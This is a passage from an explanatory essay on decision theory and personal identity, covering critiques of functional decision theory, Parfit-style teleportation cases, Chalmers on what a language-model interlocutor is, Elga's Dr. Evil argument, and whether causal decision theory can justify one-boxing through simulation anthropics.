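MacAskill used this kind of ambiguity against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the foreign one displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill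 sees no deeper fact that would settle which algorithm it runs. Whether Newcomb's predictor ran your algorithm would likewise depend on how one interprets her computer, and so would FDT's advice.

A commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one matches a state of the other, and matching states lead to matching states. If your simulation answers in French, you can compare the pair "one box" and *une boîte* with the pair "two boxes" and *deux boîtes*, and see that the first pays more. The simulation may also be slower than you and use more power, but you can ignore both differences because neither affects the money.

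Another commenter noticed that the foreign display depends on the sum under either interpretation. If 2 + 2 came to 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5. This seems to answer the example. Both displays follow from the result of one calculation, which is all a logical link requires, whether or not we call the algorithms the same.

MacAskill also worried that some process in the American economy might happen to be isomorphic to your algorithm. You would then have to suppose that the economy changes with your choice, and that effect could matter far more than the contents of a box. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, agreed that a satisfactory account of computation must not have this consequence, and called this problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism is one attempt.) But he thought we need an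 account anyway. He held that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are taking place in it, and that someone who denies there are facts about this can't hold a computational theory of the mind.

Predictors who run no simulation raise a different difficulty. MacAskill imagines one who goes by nationality, one who knows how you have acted before, and one who has painted the clear box green because it is your favourite colour and you will struggle to leave it behind. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped to develop FDT, replied that you should ask whether the predictor relies on features you can control through your decision. You can't control your nationality. If the predictor always fills the opaque box for Scots and never for the English, an English person who takes only that box gets nothing. EDT then also recommends taking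 both boxes to anyone who knows the rule and their own nationality.

Demski thought there might be a weak link even here. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and this tale explains why you take both boxes. If you had taken one box, those other Scots might have done so too. Demski doubted this would be enough to change the prediction, but that depends on how the predictor uses the numbers. If she fills the box for every Scot when most Scots take one box, a rise from 70% to 80% makes no difference. If she fills it with a probability equal to that percentage, the same rise adds 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 to your expected winnings, far more than the $1,000 you give up.

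MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates predictors from other causes. A lesion might influence both your choice and the contents of the box directly, or it might influence the contents through someone who looks at the lesion and fills the box accordingly. That person might understand a lot or very little about what they are doing. Somewhere in this series of cases, a tiny physical change would make FDT switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Both Demski and the MIRI employee replied that every theory has such switching points. For example, a traveller who wants the cheaper of two hotels will switch when a small price rise makes the other one cheaper.

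But the traveller loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong hotel when the prices are nearly equal. If a process either runs your algorithm or doesn't, the advantage of taking one box jumps from −$1,000 when it doesn't to $999,000 when it does. The comparison with hotels works only if links can be weak as well as strong, as they can in Dai's approach.

### Building the shared part on purpose

A commenter on Soares's notes to Carlsmith suggested that we stop looking for the right boundary inside each agent. How much information is built into a decision algorithm, and how much it receives as input, can vary. Other agents can't share the algorithm if too much information about one particular agent is built in, but with too little, it may run out of time or memory before it reaches a decision. The best compromise depends on which agents have to coordinate.

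The commenter therefore proposed starting from common knowledge, meaning what all the parties know, know that the others know, and so on. The parties can treat this knowledge as a single algorithm, an "adjudicator", which belongs to none of them individually, and each can allow it some influence over their actions. The adjudicator can take this influence into account in its decisions to the extent that the influence is itself common knowledge.

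In the game with forty players, some might know nothing about each other except that they understand the rules and would follow an adjudicator. That could be enough for the adjudicator to choose "give" on behalf of any group of four or more. They wouldn't have to find out whether they already had the same decision algorithm, which would be much harder.

The players still have to decide whether to let the adjudicator influence them. A selfish player would prefer to ignore it while the others follow it. If the players' decisions to follow it are linked, each can do better by following, but then their decisions were already linked before there was an adjudicator. If the decisions aren't linked, each player does better by keeping the money. The proposal explains what linked parties could share, but not which parties are linked.

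### When is it valid to call something an agent?

John Wentworth considers the boundary from outside the agent in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*. Calling running code an agent is already an abstraction, because it replaces the loops and arithmetic with the statement that the output maximizes some objective. Wentworth asks when this abstraction is valid.

His test comes from how we describe stars. Astronomers treat a distant star as a point with a certain mass, position and momentum, and ignore the movements of its plasma. This works because, once those quantities are known, the plasma movements in one star give practically no further information about those in another. In general, an abstraction is valid if the details it drops from separate components are independent given what it keeps.

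Two instances of the same program fail this test if we treat them as two agents, because the details of how one calculates its output are the same in the other and so aren't independent. If we instead draw one box around both instances and their source code, no correlated details lie outside it. This suggests that a single agent chooses for both, which is close to FDT's conclusion, although Wentworth reached it by asking how to describe the system instead of what the system should do.

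A reader objected that two distant stars could happen to be identical without making calculations about our sun less accurate. Wentworth agreed that chance matches are harmless, as when two dice show the same number. The abstraction fails when details are systematically correlated.

Wentworth also listed "glaring problems" with the test. The payoffs depend on which buttons the programs press and not on how they calculate, so it is unclear why anyone, including the agents, should care about correlations between the details of their calculations. He tentatively answered that an agent doesn't know its own output in advance, so a correlation in the details is informative about the outputs. He wasn't satisfied with this answer and called the gap "kind of embarrassing". The test also misses agents that arrived at the same function independently, like calculators from opposite ends of the universe.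 He deferred to Demski on such cases, who argues that correlations matter when they exist for a reason, and not just when two agents happen to have the same code.

The test may also draw the box too widely. Wentworth compares the two instances to organisms of the same species, since one organism's genome carries information about the other's. If that is enough to make separate boxes invalid, then no human is a separate agent, and we move back towards Hanson's agent that chooses for everything. We could avoid this by allowing a small amount of correlation, but we would then have to decide how much.

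Another commenter doubted that a description from outside could be enough. Decision problems are about "you", with two banknotes on "the" table in front of you, and the commenter thought physics would also need a first-person element before anyone could connect it to decision problems. Even with a perfect test for valid boxes, you wouldn't know which box was yours.

### Does a body have clearer boundaries?

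It may seem easier to be a body than a computation. A body's edges are vague too, and there may be no answer to whether a loose hair or the bacteria in your gut are part of you. But the answer wouldn't affect which button you press or what the press causes. With computations, the level of description can matter. In the game with forty players, moving between levels changed the number of links from 0 to 27.

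The agent's boundaries in time matter more. Suppose gym membership costs $300 and is worth $500 to you if you go. If the agent includes your body over the coming months, it can choose to join and go, and gain $200. If it includes only your body today, it can only predict whether you will go later. With a 30% chance that you will, joining is worth 0.3 × $500 − $300 = −$150. You should therefore join under the first description but not the second, even though the case involves no duplicate or predictor.

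Copies also cause trouble for the view that an agent is a physical part of the world. Some computers have two processors that run the same program in step, so that a mismatch reveals a fault. Suppose two such processors play the two-button game from the opening example. As with the copies in their rooms, CDT recommends cooperating if they are one agent and defecting if they are two.

A causal decision theorist could say that processors belong to the same agent only if they influence each other while deciding. This is reasonable, but influence comes in degrees. We could connect the processors by a wire that carries one signal a day, then increase the traffic until they constantly exchange partial results. At some point the two agents become one, and CDT's advice changes from "defect" to "cooperate". MacAskill objected to the same kind of jump in FDT.

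CDT has an advantage in imagining alternatives. A physical system goes through one state after another, and we can ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed. This breaks a law of physics at one moment but gives a definite answer. A reader made this point in reply to Demski, who had argued that physics is mathematics, so CDT must also suppose mathematical falsehoods in the end. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument as he had stated it.

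But an agent can use such answers only if it knows the causal structure of its situation, and copies of the agent make that structure hard to learn. Demski imagines a robot that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself. The other player's move always matches its own, so the robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls the other player directly than to discover that they run on separate computers.

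So thinking of yourself as a body avoids most of the difficulty only if you also follow CDT and have no close copies. A one-boxer who thinks of themselves as a body knows whose money to count, but also needs to know how many of the other thirty-nine players will press the same button.

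## Does a person continue as a body or as a pattern?

Someone who refuses to give money in the forty-player game is protecting $1,000 for the person who will wake up in their bed tomorrow, and they assume they will be that person. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person from one day to the next, and some of their answers are more compatible than others with the idea that a person is a computation.

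### The scanner and the duplicate

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made a teleportation case central to the subject. You step into a booth on Earth, where a scanner records the exact state of every cell in your body and destroys the body. The record is sent by radio to Mars, where a machine builds a duplicate out of local matter. The person who steps out remembers entering the booth and has the same plans you had. In a second version, the scanner leaves your body unharmed, so one person walks out of the booth on Earth and another on Mars.

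In *The Human Animal* (1997), Eric Olson argued that each of us is a living organism, which continues for as long as its vital processes do. Survival doesn't depend on memory or character, so a person in a permanent coma still exists. In the first version, therefore, the scanner kills you, and a new organism on Mars seems to remember your life. In the second version, you stay on Earth. Olson points out that an animal is sitting in your chair and has your brain, so presumably it thinks. If you were not that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and you would have trouble telling which one you were.

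The best-known objection to Olson's view concerns transplants. Many people feel that if surgeons moved your cerebrum into another body, you would go with it. But the organism would stay behind, alive and with a largely empty skull, just as a kidney donor stays behind when the kidney is removed. Muñoz-Corcuera (2023), in *The Transplant Intuition as an Argument for the Biological Approach*, defends Olson's view by appealing to our understanding of brain death. He argues that either we should reject the intuition, or the psychological approach loses one of its main attractions, its ability to explain what matters in survival.

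That psychological approach goes back to John Locke, who held that a person extends as far back as their memory does. Thomas Reid replied with a story about a general. As a boy, he was flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captured an enemy flag and still remembered the flogging. As a general, he remembered capturing the flag but had forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. This is impossible because identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

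Modern versions avoid the problem by using overlapping chains of direct psychological connections, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. These chains connect the general to the boy he has forgotten being. Parfit used the name "relation R" for psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. As the essay *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* explains, he argued that any cause will do for preserving what matters. On this view, a radio signal preserves what matters as well as a living brain does, and the first version of the scanner case is just a way of travelling.

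The roboticist Hans Moravec distinguished body from pattern differently in *Mind Children* (1988). On what he called body identity, a person is the stuff a human body is made of. On pattern identity, which he preferred, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever machinery supports it. Because a body replaces most of its atoms over the years, Moravec concluded that only the pattern lasts. This is a good argument against identifying a person with their atoms, but not against Olson's view, because organisms normally take in new matter and get rid of the old.

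dePonySum, in a philosophy forum post, separates two choices that are easy to run together. You can identify with your body or with your mind, and you can think that what has to last is a substance or an arrangement. Someone who identifies with the arrangement of their body survives the trip to Mars, since the machine there reproduces it. Someone who identifies with their mind, but thinks a mind needs the same brain throughout, dies in the booth.

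The philosopher Alex Byrne asks why copying a mind into a computer, known as uploading, would produce anything more than a perfect impersonator of the original person. Questioning the copy wouldn't settle the question, because a perfect impersonator would also give all the right answers.

Another view, the further-fact view, holds that identity is something beyond any such continuity. According to *Personal Identity*, nearly all theorists today reject souls and other separately existing selves, but one can do so and still hold that identity involves some fact beyond brains, bodies, and mental and physical events. A complete description of both booths would then leave out where you are. Soares, in his example of the two rooms, denies that such a fact exists.

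### When the scanner makes two

The version in which the scanner leaves your body intact is harder for the psychological view. The person on Mars has the same psychological links to you as if the scanner had destroyed your body. If those links are enough to make the duplicate you in one case, they should be enough in the other. But the person on Earth has the same links. If both were you, they would be the same person, yet they can be in different places doing different things at the same time.

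Saying that the person on Earth is you because they have the original body concedes a good deal to Olson. It also doesn't settle the case where the scanner destroys your body and the signal reaches two machines, one on Mars and one on Venus, since neither duplicate has the better claim to be you.

Some defenders of the psychological view therefore add the condition that a later person is you only if nobody else is equally continuous with you. Whether you reach Mars then depends on what happens on Venus. Suppose an engineer on Venus will switch on the second machine unless you pay her $1,000. On this account, paying saves your life. But the person on Mars will have the same body, memories and experiences that afternoon whether or not you pay, so a selfish traveller would be spending $1,000 only to change whether it is true to say that this person is them.

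In *Survival and Identity* (1976), Lewis tried to avoid this by changing how we count people. He took a person to be made up of brief stages spread over time. All the stages of one person stand in relation R to each other, and the person includes every stage that stands in R to all the rest. The later stages on Mars don't stand in R to the later stages on Venus, so there are two people. Both include all the stages before the scan, just as two different roads can share a stretch before they fork.

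It follows that two people stepped into the booth. Lewis made this easier to accept by letting us count people who share a stage at a given time as one, just as someone who walks across a stretch of tarmac shared by two roads has crossed one road. Strictly, though, the number of people in your chair now depends on what scanners do years from now. If a signal eventually reaches ten planets, ten people have shared your body all along.

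Parfit also objected with a case in which the duplicate on Mars dies within the hour and the one on Venus lives to ninety. Before the scan, these two people shared every thought, including the hope of living on. The stage that had this hope stands in relation R to the long life on Venus, so the person who dies on Mars had everything that matters in survival but didn't survive. Lewis answered that a shared stage cannot hope for the survival of one of the people who share it and not the other. It can only hope that at least one of them lives on, and in this case one does.

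Stage theory, a related account, identifies you with your present stage alone. "I will be on Mars" is true if a suitably related stage will be there. "I will be on Venus" can also be true, without anyone being identical to two people. This is close to what Soares says about the person whose hand still covers the quantum coin.

Parfit concluded that relation R, not identity, is what matters in survival. When the signal reaches both planets, you have that relation to two people, so anyone who calls this death has to admit that death can be about as good as living. Parfit applied the idea to a less comfortable case, in which the scanner leaves you on Earth but damages your heart. You will die in a few days, and your duplicate on Mars will carry on with your life. The duplicate won't remember those last days, but some sleeping pills erase the memory of the hour before sleep, and nobody thinks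 of that hour as the end of a person. Parfit held that your prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though even most people who accept his view would probably not find this comforting in that position.

He also held that whether a person persists through some change can be an empty question, meaning that "yes" and "no" describe the same facts. Pollock (2020) argues that the question is always empty. On this view, we could describe an ordinary day as containing one lasting person or a series of momentary ones, and both descriptions would be equally accurate.

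*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* uses Parfit's claim to argue that people who hope to upload themselves hold conflicting assumptions. It argues that assuming their own survival matters makes sense only if identity is a further fact, whereas assuming that uploading would preserve them makes sense only if identity is just a matter of certain patterns.

Anyone who says "I care about the program in the other room because it is me" faces a similar problem. If being you consists in having a certain pattern, then "it is me" adds nothing to "it has this pattern", so the reason to care has to come from the pattern itself.

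### Can a computation die?

If one thing has a property that another lacks, they are two different things. You were born, you have changed since breakfast, and you will die. An abstract computation, like the sum that both calculators carry out, was the same before anyone built a calculator and will be the same after the last one is gone. It has no beginning and cannot change or end, so you are not an abstract computation.

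A defender of the view that a person is an abstract computation might say that a computation dies when it no longer runs anywhere. But the end of its last run leaves the computation unchanged, just as a symphony is unchanged after its last performance. Someone who dreads that end cares about the physical runs and has stopped identifying with the abstract computation.

Another option is to accept that nobody ever dies. Perhaps the reader of Roko's poll who thought that existence is what mathematical possibility feels like could accept this. That reader would then need a further argument to explain what is wrong with switching off the only machine that runs a person, or what anyone gains by leaving a burning building.

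Change is as hard to explain as death if a person is an abstract computation. If the computation includes only what you have perceived so far, every new perception replaces it with a different one. If it includes your responses to every possible observation, like the policies that UDT agents choose, it stays the same while you learn Spanish and grow old, so whatever is learning Spanish must be something else. If it includes your whole life, it contains a description of the change, as a film reel contains a whole story, but it still doesn't change.

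Moravec can escape most of this, because the pattern he describes is a process in a head. A wave is a pattern of that kind. It starts in a storm and ends on a beach, even though it isn't made of any particular water, since the water mostly rises and falls as the wave passes through. A person could be like that. But two waves with exactly the same shape, one off Cornwall and the other off Hawaii, are still two waves.

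The word "pattern" can mean two things, and each supports only part of what people want from it. Soares concludes from the symmetry between the rooms of two exact copies that both are literally you. If so, you are something that can be in two places at once, like a shape. But something that can die is more like a wave. It is easy to argue that a person is a pattern in the wave sense and then assume, without further argument, that a person can be in two places at once.

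None of this counts against FDT, since a person can follow it without being a computation.

### Instances and series

If a person is an instance of a computation rather than the computation itself, the person can die, but too easily. An instance begins when something starts to run the computation and ends when it stops. If technicians pause an emulated mind on one machine and resume it on another, one instance ends and a second begins, so every hardware upgrade would kill the person.

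We can avoid this by linking the instances. Each one starts from the complete state where the previous one stopped, and the person is the whole series. In the first version of the scanner case, you reach Mars, because the duplicate there starts from the state the scanner recorded. If your body also stays on Earth, the series forks, and we again have to choose between Lewis's view and Parfit's.

This is close to the physical view. The members of the series are physical events with places and dates, and something physical, such as a radio signal or a disk, has to carry the state from one to the next. Olson's organism also replaces its parts while its earlier states cause later ones. But Olson thinks the process that has to continue is life, while the defender of the series thinks it is the computation, even if no cell, brain or organism lasts.

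A series also leaves out many things that share your computation. If someone copies a program and puts the copies in separate rooms, both belong to branches of one series. But if a civilisation in another galaxy independently wrote the same program and gave it the same input, that run would belong to a different series, because no state passed between the two. One decision would still settle what both programs do. Anyone who adopts this repair therefore has to accept that they control things other than themselves, and can no longer explain that control by saying that they are in both places.

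The same options come up for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what the other party in such a conversation is. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he rejects the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and because it behaves very differently in different contexts. He rejects the hardware because one conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California. He settles on a thread, a series of instances that each receive the conversation so far from the one before. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes him as calling this handover roughly a memory relation and leaning towards psychological views of identity. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a transcript is far too thin a link, and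 compares it to a new doctor reading the old doctor's notes. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward the results of its internal processing of earlier words, which hold much more information than the transcript. They therefore prefer the run of a single model over a thread that passes between models. Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also argues against Birch's view that the character in such a conversation is only a projection by the user.

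### Would you accept a replacement?

Readers of Soares's notes to Carlsmith argued about a case much like the first version of the scanner. One commenter agreed that exact copies count as the same agent for decision-making, but would not want to be killed and instantly replaced by an exact copy, because the copy "isn't me in the stream-of-consciousness-that-forms-my-self sense".

A second participant asked how the commenter could know this. If something destroyed and recreated the entire universe countless times every second, nobody would notice. We would be like characters in a film, whose experience at any moment is contained in the current frame, so they cannot detect what happens between frames. A teleporter preserves memory as well as any routine action does. The participant concluded that it must be an illusion to feel that something in you persists from moment to moment but would fail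 to arrive on Mars. On this view, you should expect to have the experiences of every later person who has the right memories, even if there are several.

The commenter replied that such constant destruction would be sad even if nobody could notice it. If Omega killed everyone in half the future branches of a quantum universe, people in the other branches would experience nothing unusual, but it would still be terrible. The commenter also pointed out that an original and a copy have different histories, because only the original has the body that was there a moment ago.

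The commenter's position is consistent. You can treat a copy's choice as settled by your own and still want your body to live, because whether your choice settles the copy's is a separate question from what you want to survive. But this doesn't show that the copy is a different person. The second participant's argument is also limited. If you would feel continuous whether or not anything continued, the feeling is not evidence of a lasting self, but it isn't evidence for the pattern view either, since the person on Mars would report a smooth journey even if Olson is right and the traveller is dead. The example of Omega also suggests that a difference nobody experiences can still matter.

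A third participant thought the question had no wrong answer. Someone who says "I am my body" can agree with everyone else about where each atom will go, including the duplicate's atoms, and differ only in which thing they want to survive. A fourth disagreed, arguing that if you define yourself as your body plus your house, no consciousness ends when the house falls down. In this participant's view, people who refuse to use a teleporter falsely expect to black out forever. The participant also claimed that nobody who examined all their beliefs together could go on believing that they were their body.

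The third participant is right that a list of atoms and their positions doesn't settle the question. But people often value one thing because of what they believe about another. Someone may want to protect their body only because they think their experience will end without it, and an argument about what that ending could consist of might change their mind. Someone who wants their body to last for its own sake has no reason to be persuaded by that argument.

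As for whether anyone can believe the body view on reflection, quite a few professional philosophers say they do. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers in its target group completed, asked about three relevant topics:

| Question | Answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| What is personal identity? | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9% | 26.6% |
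| Does a person survive a teletransporter that uses new matter? | Survival 35.2%, death 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Does a person survive if a digital emulation replaces their brain? | Survival 27.5%, death 54.2% | 18.4% |

(The first row adds up to more than 100% because some people endorsed several views.)

The psychological view is the most popular, but more respondents think the teletransporter kills the traveller than think the traveller survives. The psychological view was accepted or leaned towards by 705 respondents, while 555 chose survival, so at least 150 of the 705 did not say that the traveller survives. Some of them may think that psychological continuity requires the same brain. Survival is an even less popular answer for uploading, chosen by a little over a quarter of those who answered. Uploading replaces the brain with something that runs the same computation on different machinery,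 so anyone who thinks that they are their computation should expect to survive it.

### Does control give you a reason to care?

Even people who agree about survival can disagree about the value of a copy that runs in step with them. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom argued that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, he reasoned, our actions might make no difference to what anyone feels, because in a large enough universe every possible human brain state occurs somewhere anyway. Torturing someone would then add no pain to the world.

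Dai reached a less settled view in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009). Omega tells you that you and everyone you know live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different places. The organisation that runs them is almost out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one, or it can take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. If every copy has the same value, the two options are equal:

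- Keep one: 1 copy for certain
- Gamble: 0.01 × 100 = 1 copy on average

Dai preferred to keep one copy for certain, and guessed that most people would. He took this as a sign that extra identical copies add little value. If the value of the copies rose only with the square root of their number, for example, the gamble would be worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and the sure option 1. But Dai noted that if losing copies hardly matters as long as one remains, then we should hardly mind dying, provided that copies of us live on in other quantum branches or other possible worlds. Few people feel that way, and he had no theory to explain the difference.

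The example may also show less about copies than it seems to. If the 100 simulations contained 100 different civilisations, many people would still rather save one for certain than accept a 99% chance of losing everything. To isolate the value of copies, we would have to test whether people prefer the safe option more strongly when the civilisations are identical.

Neither discussion relies on control, and control doesn't settle their question. Suppose your computation runs in 100 places. If it outputs "rest", every instance has a pleasant hour, at a total cost of $300. You value such an hour at $50 for one person. If Bostrom is right that all the experiences count, resting is worth 100 × $50 = $5,000, so you should rest. If the experiences count only once, resting is worth $50, so you should not. On both views, your decision determines what happens in all 100 places.

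Parfit's relation R gives a selfish person some reason to care about copies, but only at certain times. In the earlier case, one instance can pay $400 to save another from losing $1,000. Suppose both come from one person, whom a scanner copied overnight. The evening before, that person stands in relation R to both of the people who will wake up, and so has the same reason to care about each. That person will want the first to pay, since $400 is less than $1,000.

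By the next morning, the instance that has to pay stands in relation R to its own future but not to the other instance's, and neither will become the other. If the paying instance is selfish, it no longer has the sleeper's reason, even though its decision still determines what both instances do. An instance in another galaxy that happens to run the same computation never had that reason, because it and the paying instance never shared a past self.

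## How should you choose if you cannot tell which copy you are?

The instance that had to decide about the $400 knew that it was the one who would pay, but copies can't always tell which one they are. If a scanner duplicates you while you sleep and the duplicate wakes in an identical bedroom, you could know every fact about both rooms and still not know which one you were in. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. You know what the world is like, but not which person or copy in it you are, or what time it is. If you think of yourself as a physical thing, you can ask how likely you are to be in each room and choose accordingly. But if you think of yourself as the computation that runs in both, you may think the question of which room you are in doesn't arise.

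### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him in a message that it has just created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if it surrenders within ten minutes and torture it otherwise.

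Dr. Evil is indexically selfish, meaning he cares only about what happens to this instance of himself and not to its duplicates. Elga argues that he should surrender anyway, because he can't rule out that he is a duplicate.

Dr. Evil cannot use his memories of growing up as a young mastermind to work out whether he is the original, because the duplicate remembers that childhood equally well. Elga compares him with O'Leary, who has to spend the night in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes and remembers no earlier awakening, he learns nothing about the time, because he would not remember one at 2:00 either.

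Elga puts the two possibilities at exactly 50% each. Under his principle of Indifference, if you know that your present state of mind occurs several times in one world, in different people or at different times, you should give equal credence, or degree of belief, to being each of them. The principle doesn't cover comparisons between different possible worlds, so you don't have to take seriously the idea that nothing exists except your brain in a vat. But if a maintenance man dusting a roomful of brains in vats discovers that many of them are having the experience of dusting brains in vats, he should conclude that he is probably one of those brains.

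Let *V* be the value to Dr. Evil of carrying out his plan, and let *T* be how bad the torture would be. By surrendering, he loses *V* if he is the original and avoids *T* if he is the duplicate. With equal credences, he should surrender if *T* is greater than *V*. If he were 80% sure of being the original, he should surrender only if *T* were more than four times *V*.

### Does the argument for 50% assume its conclusion?

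Elga supports the principle with a story about Al. Researchers duplicate Al overnight and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. In the morning, both people wake up with the same experiences. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
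2. If he found out that he was Al, it should stay at 10%, because the duplication happens in the same way whichever side comes up.
3. If he found out only that "either it was heads and I am Al, or it was tails and I am the duplicate", it should also stay at 10%.

These claims imply that he should give equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate. Let *x* be the probability that the coin landed heads and he is Al. By the second claim, "tails and Al" has probability 9*x*, and by the third, so does "tails and duplicate". The probability of tails is therefore 18*x*. It is also 90%, so *x* is 5%. Heads has probability 10%, so "heads and duplicate" must also be 5%. He therefore has a 50% chance of being Al and a 50% chance of being the duplicate.

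Only the third claim is controversial. To defend it, Elga changes the story so that the researchers wake just one of the two, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, and keep the other in a coma. Whoever wakes up then has exactly the information assumed in the third claim. According to Elga, this person knows no more about the coin than Al did the night before, and so should still give heads a probability of 10%. If people who woke in this situation trusted their memories, they would always conclude that they were Al and that the coin had landed heads, even though it usually lands tails.

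Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this reasoning is circular. The person who wakes has lost a piece of information, namely that he is Al, and has learned that his identity now matches the result of the toss. What he should think about the coin therefore depends on how likely he considers it that he is Al. Suppose that in the original story he would have been 80% sure of it. By the ordinary rules of probability, his credence in heads when he wakes alone should be

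(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

It stays at 10% only if he started with 50%, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga told Azhar and colleagues by email that one could accept the third claim as a premise because it is appealing in itself. They don't find it appealing, but they still consider equal credence reasonable for someone with no reason to favour either possibility. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plan.

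Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, thinks that principles like Elga's confuse uncertainty with risk. Unlike with a coin toss, Dr. Evil has no known odds for being the duplicate. Azhar and colleagues report Weatherson's suggestion that a range of credences might suit such questions better than a single number. But a range doesn't always settle what to do. If Dr. Evil's credence in being the duplicate runs from 20% to 80%, it settles his choice only when *T* is more than four times *V* or less than a quarter of it.

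Elga is uneasy about a different consequence, which is that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and due to be tortured if it surrendered. With a hundred of them, he would have only a 1 in 102 chance of being the Force's duplicate and a 100 in 102 chance of being one of the brains, so he should hold out. The Force could have responded by making thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil by making millions of brains.

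### Could you be the predictor's simulation?

Some writers have used the same kind of uncertainty to argue that a causal decision theorist should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor makes the forecast by running a simulation of you that has all your present experiences. You might be that simulation, and in that case your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the basic sum. If you have a 50% chance of being simulated, taking one box is better on average by

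0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The simulation must not be able to tell that it is a simulation. If it knew, for example from a notice on its wall, it could take one box while the real person took both, and the forecast would be wrong.

Carlsmith works through the case in more detail, supposing that you have a 50% chance of being the simulation, that both instances care only about the real person's money, and that you start out 99% confident that each instance will take one box. If you are the simulation and take one box, the real person gets $1,000,000, plus another $1,000 in the 1% of cases where they take both. If you are the real person, the box has a 99% chance of being full whatever you do.

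| | If you are the simulation | If you are the real person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,010 | $990,000 | $995,005 |
| Take both | $10 | $991,000 | $495,505 |

CDT therefore recommends one box. It would do so even if you began by expecting both instances to take two, so you couldn't keep that expectation. The recommendation holds for any chance of being the simulation above 1 in 1,001, not only 50%, because a simulated choice affects the payoff a thousand times as much as a real one.

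Carlsmith has four objections to this way of rescuing CDT. One is that it fails if you are indexically selfish. Suppose the predictor will switch off the simulation as soon as it has chosen, so that it gets nothing either way, and it doesn't care about the real person. You now start out 99% confident that both instances will take both boxes:

| | If you are the simulation | If you are the real person | Average |
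|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Take both | $0 | $11,000 | $5,500 |

Taking both boxes is better as long as you have any chance of being real, however small. Carlsmith argues that anyone who says the simulation ought to care about the real person is criticising what the agent wants, which decision theorists normally take as given.

He also points out that the method doesn't work for the two identical programs that can send each other money. Under CDT, each program should defect whichever room it is in, so being unsure of the room makes no difference. The method also doesn't help with the twins in blue and red hats, who already know which twin they are.

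Another objection is that a predictor may not need to simulate you. She could base her prediction on your genes or on the behaviour of people like you, and then there may be no simulated copy that you could be.

Finally, Carlsmith says that the possibility of being simulated isn't what convinces him to take one box. He imagines practising with toy money as often as he likes, with a predictor who is right every time, even when he switches boxes at the last moment or makes himself dizzy before choosing. After enough rounds, he would feel that he could decide what the box contained. He admits that this is most persuasive if the predictor can forecast even such arbitrary behaviour. He is describing what convinces him, which doesn't refute the simulation argument. The objection from selfishness is harder to answer, because it applies even if the argument is right about where you might be.

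### When can CDT match the best plan?

To test the limits of the approach, Cooper and colleagues allowed CDT any reasonable beliefs about where the agent is. They compared its advice with the policy the agent would have chosen in advance, taking into account everything that policy is evidence about. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box.

The same reasoning extends to imperfect predictors. A predictor who is right 75% of the time might toss a fair coin, then decide at random whether to fill the box if it lands heads, and simulate you if it lands tails. You could then be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation. Generalised thirding gives each situation a credence proportional to the number of times you expect it to occur. The three are equally likely under this rule, so you have a one in three chance of being the simulation. A rival rule,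 "halfing", keeps heads and tails at 50% each, which lowers that chance to one in four. CDT recommends taking one box in both cases.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that this works whenever everything that depends on you does so through exact copies of you. In such cases, CDT with generalised thirding always permits the policy that is best in advance, meaning that an agent who expects to follow that policy can't do better, by CDT's standards, by choosing a different action when the time comes.

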